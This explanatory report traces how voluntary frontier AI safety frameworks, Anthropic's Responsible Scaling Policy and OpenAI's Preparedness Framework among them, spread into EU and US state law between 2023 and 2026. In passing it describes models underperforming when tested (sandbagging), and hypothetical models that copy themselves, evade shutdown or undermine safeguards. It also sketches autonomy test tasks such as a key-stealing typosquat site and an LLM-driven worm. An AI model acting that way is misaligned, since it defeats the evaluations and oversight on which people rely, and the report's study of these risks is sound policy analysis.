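# How voluntary AI safety frameworks spread between companies and into law, 2023–2026

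## What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what protections it will apply if it finds any. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve developers had published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The frameworks have different titles (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier AI Framework), but most cover the same few dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, and models that can act on their own or automate AI research.

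Companies voluntarily created the first frontier safety frameworks for their own use. By the end of 2025, the European Union, California and New York had begun to require them by law.

### Rules for abilities that models do not yet have

Much of what the companies wrote concerns abilities their models did not have at the time. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach in 2023, explained why in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Strong protections take a long time to build and a dangerous ability could arrive quickly, so a company that waits for the ability before starting work may be too late. He also saw a political advantage in conditional commitments, because people who doubt that dangerous models will ever arrive can agree to the same ones as people who expect them soon. The doubters think the commitments will require little more than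 some testing.

Developers need such promises partly because they can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do from the size of its training run. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its average error, called the loss, falls along a smooth, predictable curve as the developer adds computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Individual skills are much harder to predict. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) gave the example of three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The researchers compared the loss to a seasonal average and a single skill to the weather on a given day.

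Some of these jumps result from how researchers score the tests. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) cites work in which abilities that seemed to appear suddenly look gradual on a more continuous measure. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time, independently of the others, it gets 12.5% of whole answers right (0.5³). If its accuracy per digit rises to 90%, it gets 73% of whole answers right (0.9³). Scoring only whole answers can therefore make steady improvement on the digits look like a leap. This is a fair objection to calling such skills mysterious, but it helps less with forecasting danger, which usually depends on whether somebody can finish the whole task.

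Better scoring does not make every skill predictable either. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, results got worse with scale, went up and down, were noisy, showed no trend, or improved suddenly. Scores on the same common-sense quiz rose and fell in one laboratory's set-up but followed a smooth curve in another's. Lourie and colleagues used data from two existing projects, and the models they re-tested from one of them had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than the models built by the companies discussed here. They say better methods may solve the problem.

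*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly argues that well-chosen measures remove some of the irregularity, but not all of it. It also reports that two models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities beforehand. A developer can therefore expect a new model to resemble an older one with the same loss, but can't use this pattern to predict the abilities of a model with lower loss than any earlier model.

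Work done after the main training run further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Further training on instructions and human preferences can substantially change a model's performance without changing the computing power used in the main run (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026). Developers can also let a finished model use more computing power on each answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, that this second technique may undermine rules that sort models by training compute. Lawmakers still use such rules, which count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, to decide which models a law covers. Somebody has to test a model to find out whether it has a particular dangerous skill.

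### One commitment, from threat to release

The basic unit of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, the developer will put specified protections in place before continuing development or release. Developers call the stated level a capability threshold and the protections safeguards. Karnofsky uses an example about biological and chemical weapons to show what each part must do.

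It begins with a threat model, an account of how the harm could come about. Few people have the expertise to make a weapon of this kind, and very few of them would want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone with access to it. This claim could be wrong. Controls on materials might stop an amateur no matter how good the advice was. When Karnofsky wrote in 2024, researchers were still running experiments to find out how much a remote expert can help a novice.

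The developer then turns the threat into a threshold. In the Carnegie Endowment example, a model crosses the threshold when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This hypothetical person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Most companies express their thresholds as uplift, meaning how much a model improves someone's ability to do harm compared with other available tools. The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, according to the company texts METR collected.

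Testing is harder because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices a laboratory and the model, give a control group everything except the model, and count how many in each group made a weapon. Researchers can approximate it with harmless organisms and tasks that resemble the difficult steps, but such studies are slow and expensive. As of 2024 most testers relied on much cheaper tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. These questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them probably cannot replace an expert, but a good score does not show that it can.

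A model that scores poorly may do better with different prompts, extra training or additional tools, so testers have to make a serious effort to draw out its best performance. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that experimenters have caught some underperforming. Companies therefore act before a model has clearly reached the threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each did this in 2025, when they put stronger safeguards on new models. None had shown that its model could help make a biological weapon, but their tests could no longer rule it out, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*.

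Crossing the threshold triggers two kinds of safeguard:

- **Deployment limits** restrict what users can get the model to do. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for such requests as they come in, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model.
- **Weight security** protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever steals them can run the model on other machines and train the refusals away.

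The first is of little use unless the second holds. The same reasoning creates a difficulty for open models, because a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download gives up most of its control over what users do with the model.

The company checks the deployment limits through red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the system to try to make it fail. Bengio and colleagues caution that the risk is not necessarily low just because a red team finds no weakness. The result depends on who is on the team, how many attempts they make and what access the company gives them.

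If the safeguards hold up, the company releases the model, usually with a system card, a public document that describes how the company trained and tested the model and what its limits are. If the deployment limits fail, the company has to keep the model from users. If the weights are not secure, the developer in the Carnegie Endowment example should not even store the model, which in practice means pausing development when the warning signs appear. Pausing is the demanding part of the promise, and Karnofsky accepts that a company might include a competitor clause, an exit for the case where a less careful rival is about to overtake it.

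He recommends the method for sudden catastrophes that a developer can prevent, not for every risk. Harms that build up through many small incidents are harder to specify in advance, and he thinks society may do better to react once it notices them.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

Before any company had published a framework, the main public promises on AI safety in the United States were those the Biden administration announced on 21 July 2023. Seven companies made them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards*, 2023). Eight more companies joined on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

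The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the eight promises, three of which cover subjects that the frameworks later addressed. The companies promised to have internal and external testers red-team their models, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks and whether models can copy themselves. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights. According to one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, they later did worst on this promise. Finally, they promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety tests, though they could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

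Under the other five, companies would share information about risks with one another and with governments, reward outsiders who found flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, support research on bias and privacy, and build systems to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading products of OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same subjects came into force, and the administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

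They also contained no thresholds and no conditions for stopping. The introduction mentions a duty to make products safe before release, but none of the eight numbered promises defines an unsafe result or requires a company to delay a model because of one. A company could have red-teamed a new model, found that it gave real help to a would-be bioweapon maker, guarded the weights, written the report and released the model anyway without breaking any of the eight. The evaluator ARC Evals (now METR) proposed the missing conditions in September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, and Anthropic published its own policy the same month.

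### Four grades of obligation

Similar language about testing and safeguards now appears in documents that differ greatly in how binding they are. The least binding is a company's own promise. The company writes the text, judges whether it has complied, and can change the text later; all twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates. Boards, employees and outside critics can object, and a published document gives them specific text to cite.

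Companies have also made promises to governments, including the White House commitments and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks. A company that breaks such a promise embarrasses itself in front of officials who may be drafting the rules it will have to follow, but the promise itself carries no penalty.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to law. Signing is voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues report that more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. Signing gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them either way. The Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

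California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" what the law calls a frontier AI framework. The developer must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but the passage that METR quotes does not specify where those thresholds should be. A company's voluntary promise to halt development can therefore be stricter than a legal duty to publish a framework and follow it.

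The nine cases below start with the first company policy, lead up to state law, and end with the first company's retreat from part of its original promise.

| Date | Case | Kind of obligation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Company's promise |
| November 2023 and May 2024 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park and Seoul; sixteen companies promise to publish frameworks | Promise to governments |
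| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Company's promise |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Company's promise |
| 2025 | Developers deploy classifiers, separate models that block help with biological weapons | Company's promise, put into practice |
| July 2025 | The European Union publishes its Code of Practice | Code that helps show legal compliance |
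| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Statute |
| December 2025 to 2026 | New York enacts its frontier AI law; Illinois requires outside audits | Statute |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy and drops its commitment to pause | Company's promise, revised |

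## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before the proposal that inspired it became public. ARC Evals (now METR) had been developing the idea with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and had advised Anthropic on its draft. When Anthropic announced the policy, it credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the approach.

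### The proposal from ARC Evals

In its post of 26 September, ARC Evals defined a responsible scaling policy by two things: how capable a model the developer can safely handle with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to carry on. "Scaling" meant any increase in what models can do, whether it came from more computing power or from better training methods and tools. A good policy would have five components:

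- Limits: which dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to continue scaling.
- Protections: which safeguards the developer needs to contain the risk up to those limits.
- Evaluation: how the developer will catch early signs that a model is approaching a limit.
- Response: what the developer will do if a model passes a limit and the safeguards can't catch up quickly, including whether it is prepared to pause.
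- Accountability: how outsiders can check that the developer keeps its word, and how it will avoid changing the policy hastily or out of sight.

ARC Evals had consulted "several parties" on the idea. A footnote to that phrase links to public discussions of responsible scaling by Anthropic, a California state senator, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. So politicians were already discussing the idea when the first company adopted it.

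The group thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would adopt a "reasonably strong" policy within a few months. It hoped that outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, developers would learn from following them, and governments could eventually draw on that experience and hire the people who had it. OpenAI published its framework in December.

ARC Evals also suggested a competitor clause, which would let a developer continue scaling if it considered the risk from its rivals unacceptably high and had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

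### The AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) limited its policy to catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels, which set the precautions laboratories must take with dangerous organisms. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which deal with existing pathogens, the higher ASLs were meant for models that nobody had built, so Anthropic defined only the level of its current models and the next one up, and promised to define each further level before it was needed.

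| Level | Models | Security for the weights | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine | Protection against opportunistic attackers | Model cards, usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, misuse detection |
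| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of autonomy | Non-state attackers unlikely to succeed; states able to succeed only at significant expense | Experts fail to get catastrophic help from the model; stronger monitoring; fast repairs |
| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trains an ASL-3 model | Undefined | Undefined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at ASL-2. The ASL-2 safeguards largely repeated the promises Anthropic had made at the White House in July, so most of the new obligations began at ASL-3.

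A model reached ASL-3 if it had either ability in the table, or could gain one with further work for less than 1% of what its training cost. Anthropic included the second condition because someone who stole a model could probably train away its refusals for less than that. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore did not lower its level.

To assess misuse risk, Anthropic compared the model with search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of the comparison because otherwise each developer could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. It gave no number and no finished test. It was still working with biosecurity experts on the threat models, and it acknowledged disagreement on questions ranging from which threats were realistic to how much added risk was meaningful.

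The autonomy threshold was much more exact. An appendix described five sample tasks that should each take a skilled person two to eight hours. In one, the model had to set up a copy of Anthropic's service at a misspelled web address and collect the access keys of customers who mistyped the real address. In another, it had to write a worm that was controlled by a language model and spread across poorly secured computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

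That bar is lower than it sounds, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Anthropic set it low on purpose, reasoning that somebody could easily improve a model that already succeeds one time in ten. It also called the tasks placeholders and expected to change them. Anthropic needed the vaguer threshold first, when it strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons in 2025.

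The release conditions for ASL-3 went well beyond the White House commitments. In July Anthropic had promised to red-team its models. It now also promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model unless world-class experts, after at least many dozens of hours on each subject, had failed to get information from it that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. The experts would have to test every form of access Anthropic offered, and the company doubted that any ASL-3 model could pass if its weights were released. Anthropic would also run classifiers to detect misuse, keep records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and fix newly found weaknesses promptly, for example within half the time in which somebody could realistically cause a catastrophe.

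Anthropic could only guess what ASL-4 would involve. Such a model might be the main source of a national security threat, be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown in the real world, or greatly boost a malicious AI programme. The company expected to need external audits and an "affirmative case" that the model would not undermine its safeguards. Nobody knew how to make such a case in 2023, so one of the speakers in Habryka and Greenblatt's dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023) described the policy as an "IOU on the most important questions".

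### When to test and when to stop

Anthropic promised to test for the next level's abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train the same model without improvements in technique.

Anthropic designed its tests to give warning before a model became dangerous, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective compute. For example, a model might first trigger the warning at 1 unit of effective compute and become dangerous at 6. A test at 0.9 units wouldn't trigger the warning, but the next test, at 3.6 units, would do so while the model was still well short of the danger. This works only if dangerous abilities grow fairly steadily with effective compute and the testers elicit the model's best performance. Neither is certain,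 and some skills have improved far more abruptly than models' general performance.

If a test set off the alarm and the required security for the model's weights was ready, Anthropic would put it in place and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and investigate. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put the security in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete them. But the company could also conclude that the test had been too sensitive, write a new one, update the policy and resume training. Some such provision was necessary because false alarms happen, but it let Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in resuming, decide whether an alarm was false.

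These steps rested on a general promise to pause scaling or delay releases whenever Anthropic could build stronger models before it could meet its own safety requirements for them. Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and that customers would keep access to existing models during one.

The policy allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic could substantially loosen its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help in the defence. It would first consult governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. This exception was narrower than the competitor clause that ARC Evals had suggested, which did not require the rival to be a bad actor or the catastrophe to be imminent. But Anthropic did not promise to admit that its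 own scaling had become unsafe.

Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company would publish changes before they took effect. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report to the board and the Trust every quarter and point out any failures. If the board changed its mind, no outsider could use these rules to hold Anthropic to its promise to pause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records a second version in October 2024. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause.

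### Amodei's remarks at Bletchley Park

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the policy to governments and other companies at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 November 2023. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), he said that over three months he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy, and one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs. He had written several drafts from scratch and devised the safety levels himself. He advised other companies to make the safeguards part of their product plans, so that missing a safety deadline would delay training and releases. He said this approach had already forced Anthropic's security, red-teaming and other teams to hire much faster.

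Amodei's summary at the summit differed from the written policy in places. He said that a deployed ASL-3 model must "never" produce information that increases CBRN risks, even for expert red-teamers. The text the board approved required only that the experts fail to get information good enough to significantly enable a catastrophe. He also introduced autonomy as a new risk at ASL-4, although the written policy put its early signs at ASL-3.

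He said that policies like Anthropic's were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He did not want governments to copy Anthropic's text into law, since it was a first attempt and probably wrong in many ways. He hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would improve on one another's versions while governments took the best parts of each and built testing and auditing rules around them.

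### The argument over responsible scaling

By then AI safety researchers had spent weeks arguing over whether such policies would help. Some campaigners wanted an immediate pause in AI development and suspected that a conditional promise to pause would become an excuse not to pause. Several of the policy's defenders disclosed close ties to it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had helped draft it. Christiano had supplied much of the original idea, and Holden Karnofsky had helped ARC Evals present that idea. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

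In *RSPs are pauses done right*, published on 14 October, Hubinger (2023) argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end. He urged pause advocates to write that condition into a scaling policy and campaign for it, because a company or government can act on a specific condition, whereas "pause" alone does not specify what to do. He also thought companies would accept limits on future models more readily than the loss of existing revenue. He sympathised with people who had no end condition in mind, and therefore wanted a stop rather than a pause, but thought their position unrealistic for the time being.

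Hubinger saw company promises as the first stage of a longer plan. Once most companies had signed up, governments could impose the same rules on the reckless ones that had not, which he thought was the kind of problem governments were good at solving. He expected later models to be able to resist human control. Testing what those models *could* do would no longer be enough, and their developers would have to show what they *would* do, which nobody knew how to test reliably. He wanted the policies to state this and to block further scaling until researchers understood the models' inner workings well enough.

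The plan depended heavily on governments joining in. A commenter who returned to the post at the start of 2025 thought its prospects had worsened, because even Anthropic had not added requirements for ASL-4 about a year and a half after the policy came out, and lasting regulation of American companies looked unlikely to arrive in time. The commenter also said the post's title promised too much, since voluntary policies alone were unlikely to make a company pause until it had reached a reasonable level of safety. Hubinger replied that government action had been part of his plan from the start.

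In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano was more guarded. He estimated that a very good policy, effectively carried out, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, but he did not claim this for Anthropic's. He praised its concrete thresholds and security goals, and he thought the ASL-3 threshold would very probably (well over 90%) trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. But he found the tests rough, saw no adequate plan for outside audits, and considered board approval a weak check on changes. He also doubted the name, because even a tenfold reduction might leave a 1% risk of human extinction, and people could reasonably object to calling that "responsible".

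Both he and Karnofsky would have preferred a global, enforced pause that also covered the production of AI chips, if the world could agree on one. They worried that a partial pause, in which Western companies stopped training large models while chip production continued, could let developers catch up very quickly later and might push some of the work to countries with laxer rules. Karnofsky argued in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that getting people who doubted the danger to accept *any* conditions for a pause would be valuable in itself. He conceded that governments might treat the policies as sufficient and not regulate. He thought this risk fairly low, because governments would treat industry's promises as a minimum if voters wanted stricter rules. If voters did not, an industry standard that included pauses would still be a gain.

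The most detailed criticism came on 25 October from Simeon Campos, who had been working on AI standards. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Campos, 2023) compared the proposal with ISO 31000, an international risk management standard under which an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable, then estimates its current risk and reduces it to within that limit. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to keep the estimated frequency of core damage to one in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy contained no comparable figure. It described an ASL-3 model as one that would "substantially" raise the risk of catastrophe, but did not specify how much risk would remain once the safeguards were in place.

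Campos used weight security to show why this mattered. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard accepted that a state willing to spend heavily could steal a model. He thought this implied a significant chance that Russia or China would do so, and he wanted a panel of experts to estimate that chance and the possible consequences. He also argued that the emergency exception, which he called a "white knight clause", destroyed the commitment, because a company could always claim to be the responsible party that had to stay ahead. He proposed renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

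Campos answered the objection that nobody in 2023 could calculate such probabilities for a language model. He said that nuclear engineers were in a similar position in the 1970s, with few accidents to count, and that their industry became more careful by making estimates anyway. His argument was the stronger one, because even a rough estimate would have let outsiders ask whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and Christiano had been able to offer one for the ASL-3 threshold. The criticism of the emergency exception was less fair, because Anthropic's wording was much narrower than a general right to keep up with competitors.

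Others objected to the whole approach because they feared it would displace law. A reader who replied to Christiano's post called the approach regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. On this view, Anthropic had invented its own method of managing risk, and governments that adopted it would create an appearance of safety while the companies kept scaling. Control AI, a campaign group formed that October, set out to stop the Bletchley summit from endorsing responsible scaling. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* claims success, reporting that the summit's communiqué did not endorse the idea and that the British prime minister declined to use the term when asked. The group's own account does not establish that the campaign caused either outcome. Control AI also described the policies as allowing scaling "without limits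 or guardrails", but Anthropic's text had both, and the fair complaint was that Anthropic could remove them.

ARC Evals revised its post on 26 October, the day after Campos's critique appeared. In a footnote, it explained that readers had worried the post could be misread as saying that such policies could replace regulation, or that a conditional pause was as good as an immediate, reliable, global one. In the new introduction, ARC Evals stated that voluntary commitments would probably not be enough to contain the risks and that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

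The September introduction contained no such warning. In it, ARC Evals called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" and a "pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. In October it replaced "middle ground" with "broad appeal". It also softened its claim that adopting a policy should be a reliable sign that a developer *will* recognise when to stop, referring instead to the developer's *likelihood* of doing so.

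The revised post still contained no request for developers to state how much risk they considered acceptable. It kept the competitor clause and the name "responsible scaling policies", although by 2025 METR was calling the documents "frontier AI safety policies".

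## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its framework on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy took effect, and called it a beta (OpenAI, 2023). The framework scored each model separately on four kinds of danger, whereas Anthropic had assigned each model a single safety level. A bad score on any one of the four was enough to block a model's release.

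### Four dangers and two scores

The beta version graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each category. A low score meant the model added little to the danger from existing tools.

| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much faster, for example twice as fast | Finds and exploits valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help | Does this for flaws of every severity in all software, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
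| CBRN weapons | Helps experts make a known weapon | Lets someone with basic training make a weapon, or an expert develop a new threat | Lets anyone make a known weapon, or an expert develop a highly dangerous new one |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a person who can change opinion across a whole country | Can persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests |
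| Autonomy | Completes chains of actions, such as renting a server | Does open-ended research programming that brings self-improvement closer | Survives and copies itself in the outside world, or does AI research entirely alone |

OpenAI described these levels as speculative and expected to refine them. A scorecard would list two scores for every model in each category, one before mitigation and one after. For the first score, testers would remove the model's protections and use prompts and fine-tuning designed for the particular misuse. They would then repeat the tests with the protections in place.

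If a model scored high or above before mitigation, OpenAI had to harden its security against theft. After mitigation, the company could release only models that scored medium or below, and could continue developing only those that scored high or below. If a model still scored critical, only work to make it safer could continue. For example, a model that could guide a biology student through making a weapon would score high. If training it to refuse brought the score down to medium, OpenAI could release it once the security was ready.

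OpenAI would repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, a shorter interval than Anthropic's fourfold increase. A new Preparedness team would run them and report monthly. A Safety Advisory Group, drawn from across the company, would review the evidence and make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designated, would decide, and the board could overrule him. The advisory group had little power, because the company's leaders appointed its members and could act without consulting it. OpenAI also promised that independent outsiders would audit the scores, and it recommended a safety drill at least once a year.

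### How much came from Anthropic

The two policies had the same basic structure of if-then commitments. Both companies tested models in the form a determined attacker might use. Changes to Anthropic's policy required its board's approval, while OpenAI's board could reverse individual decisions.

OpenAI's framework covered persuasion, which Anthropic's policy did not. It also defined its highest risk level from the start, whereas Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later. Anthropic had written five sample tasks and a pass mark for autonomy, but OpenAI's beta had no comparable test. The beta's rules also made no exception for emergencies or reckless competitors.

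The companies differed most in how they treated safeguards. Anthropic did not let refusals lower a model's level, and it required experts to attack an ASL-3 model before its release. OpenAI allowed refusals to lower the score, and its main check was to rerun the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. A model that refuses to answer test questions will score badly on them, but this reveals little about what a skilled attacker could get out of it. OpenAI later agreed, calling this approach "flawed" in the change log of the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and replacing it.

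OpenAI may have started work on its framework before it saw Anthropic's policy, although the order of publication suggests imitation. On 26 October 2023, only five weeks after Anthropic's policy took effect, OpenAI (2023) sent the organisers of the Bletchley Park summit a paper called *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*. The paper announced the Preparedness team and the coming framework, and listed nearly the same four categories as the later framework.

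The same paper described how outside experts had tested GPT-4 before its release for help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. They found that GPT-4 could shorten some weapons-related research by several hours but was poor at building exploits, working methods of attacking a software flaw. The Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals, ran the self-replication test and found early versions of the model ineffective at it. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. The board had reviewed GPT-4 but had no say over training.

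So before September 2023 OpenAI had tested for most of these dangers and had an internal gate for releases, but it had not published thresholds or promised to stop developing a model that crossed one. It probably took both ideas from the discussion that ARC Evals and Anthropic had started, since in October it explained why it was not calling its document a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI said that models can become much more capable without growing in scale. ARC Evals had already defined "scaling" to include such improvements, so the new name did not mark a difference in substance. In December OpenAI credited other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and presented its own framework as one way of keeping its White House promises.

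In February 2025, before a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) listed the framework as progress on its commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The beta had appeared five months before the Seoul summit, so the framework predated the commitments made there.

### Version 2: fewer categories, two thresholds

OpenAI replaced the beta on 15 April 2025. In the new version, it removed the low and medium levels because they had played no practical part in its decisions, and defined the other two more clearly. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, along with security for its weights. A Critical model also needs sufficient safeguards during development,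 whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI now tracked an ability only if the danger was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. In footnotes, OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had informed the criteria and that OpenAI's new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's updated policy. These footnotes are much stronger evidence of borrowing than the dates in 2023.

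Five other dangers became "research categories":

- acting alone over long periods
- deliberately underperforming in tests, known as sandbagging
- surviving and copying itself
- undermining safeguards
- helping with nuclear or radiological weapons

OpenAI promised to study these areas and develop tests for them, but set no thresholds that would block a release. It moved nuclear weapons to this list partly because it could not fully study them without classified information, and partly because building one also requires fissile material.

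OpenAI removed persuasion from version 2 of the framework. It argued that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would rely on other measures, including limits on political campaigning with its tools and investigations of misuse. Under the beta, OpenAI might have been unable to release a model that could sway a national election, whereas version 2 set no threshold for that ability. OpenAI (2026) returned to the subject in May 2026 with a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers harmful manipulation and was published to explain how the company's practices fitted Californian and European rules.

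OpenAI made some of the remaining thresholds harder to reach and others easier. In the beta, a model was Critical if it let *anyone* make a known biological weapon. OpenAI removed that condition, so help for novices with known weapons now counts as High, and only new or fully automated threats count as Critical. In cybersecurity, OpenAI made Critical easier to reach, a change that mattered in 2026. A model now qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" rather than in all software.

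OpenAI improved its method for judging safeguards by requiring staff to list the ways a model could cause severe harm, match each one with a protection, and measure how well that protection worked. They had to consider harm that a model might cause on its own as well as harm by its users. The deciding test was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI gave no figure for how much risk could remain. Simeon Campos's main complaint about Anthropic's policy in 2023 was that it also lacked such a figure.

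Version 2 weakened some outside checks. In the beta, OpenAI wrote that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. In version 2, it wrote that it would seek outside tests if it thought a release warranted them and if they were available and feasible. It also gave safety drills a lower priority and dropped the rule about testing after each doubling of effective compute. Its newer reasoning models could improve without large training runs, which was a good reason to drop that rule but does not explain why audits should become optional. OpenAI planned to replace the rule with automated tests before every covered release.

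### The competitor clause

Version 2 also added a clause allowing OpenAI to lower its requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

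Anthropic's 2023 exception required a clearly bad actor and an imminent global catastrophe. OpenAI's exception requires only a careless competitor, so it is far easier to invoke. ARC Evals had suggested that a developer using such an exception should admit that its own scaling was no longer safe. OpenAI would instead be claiming that its decision made little difference.

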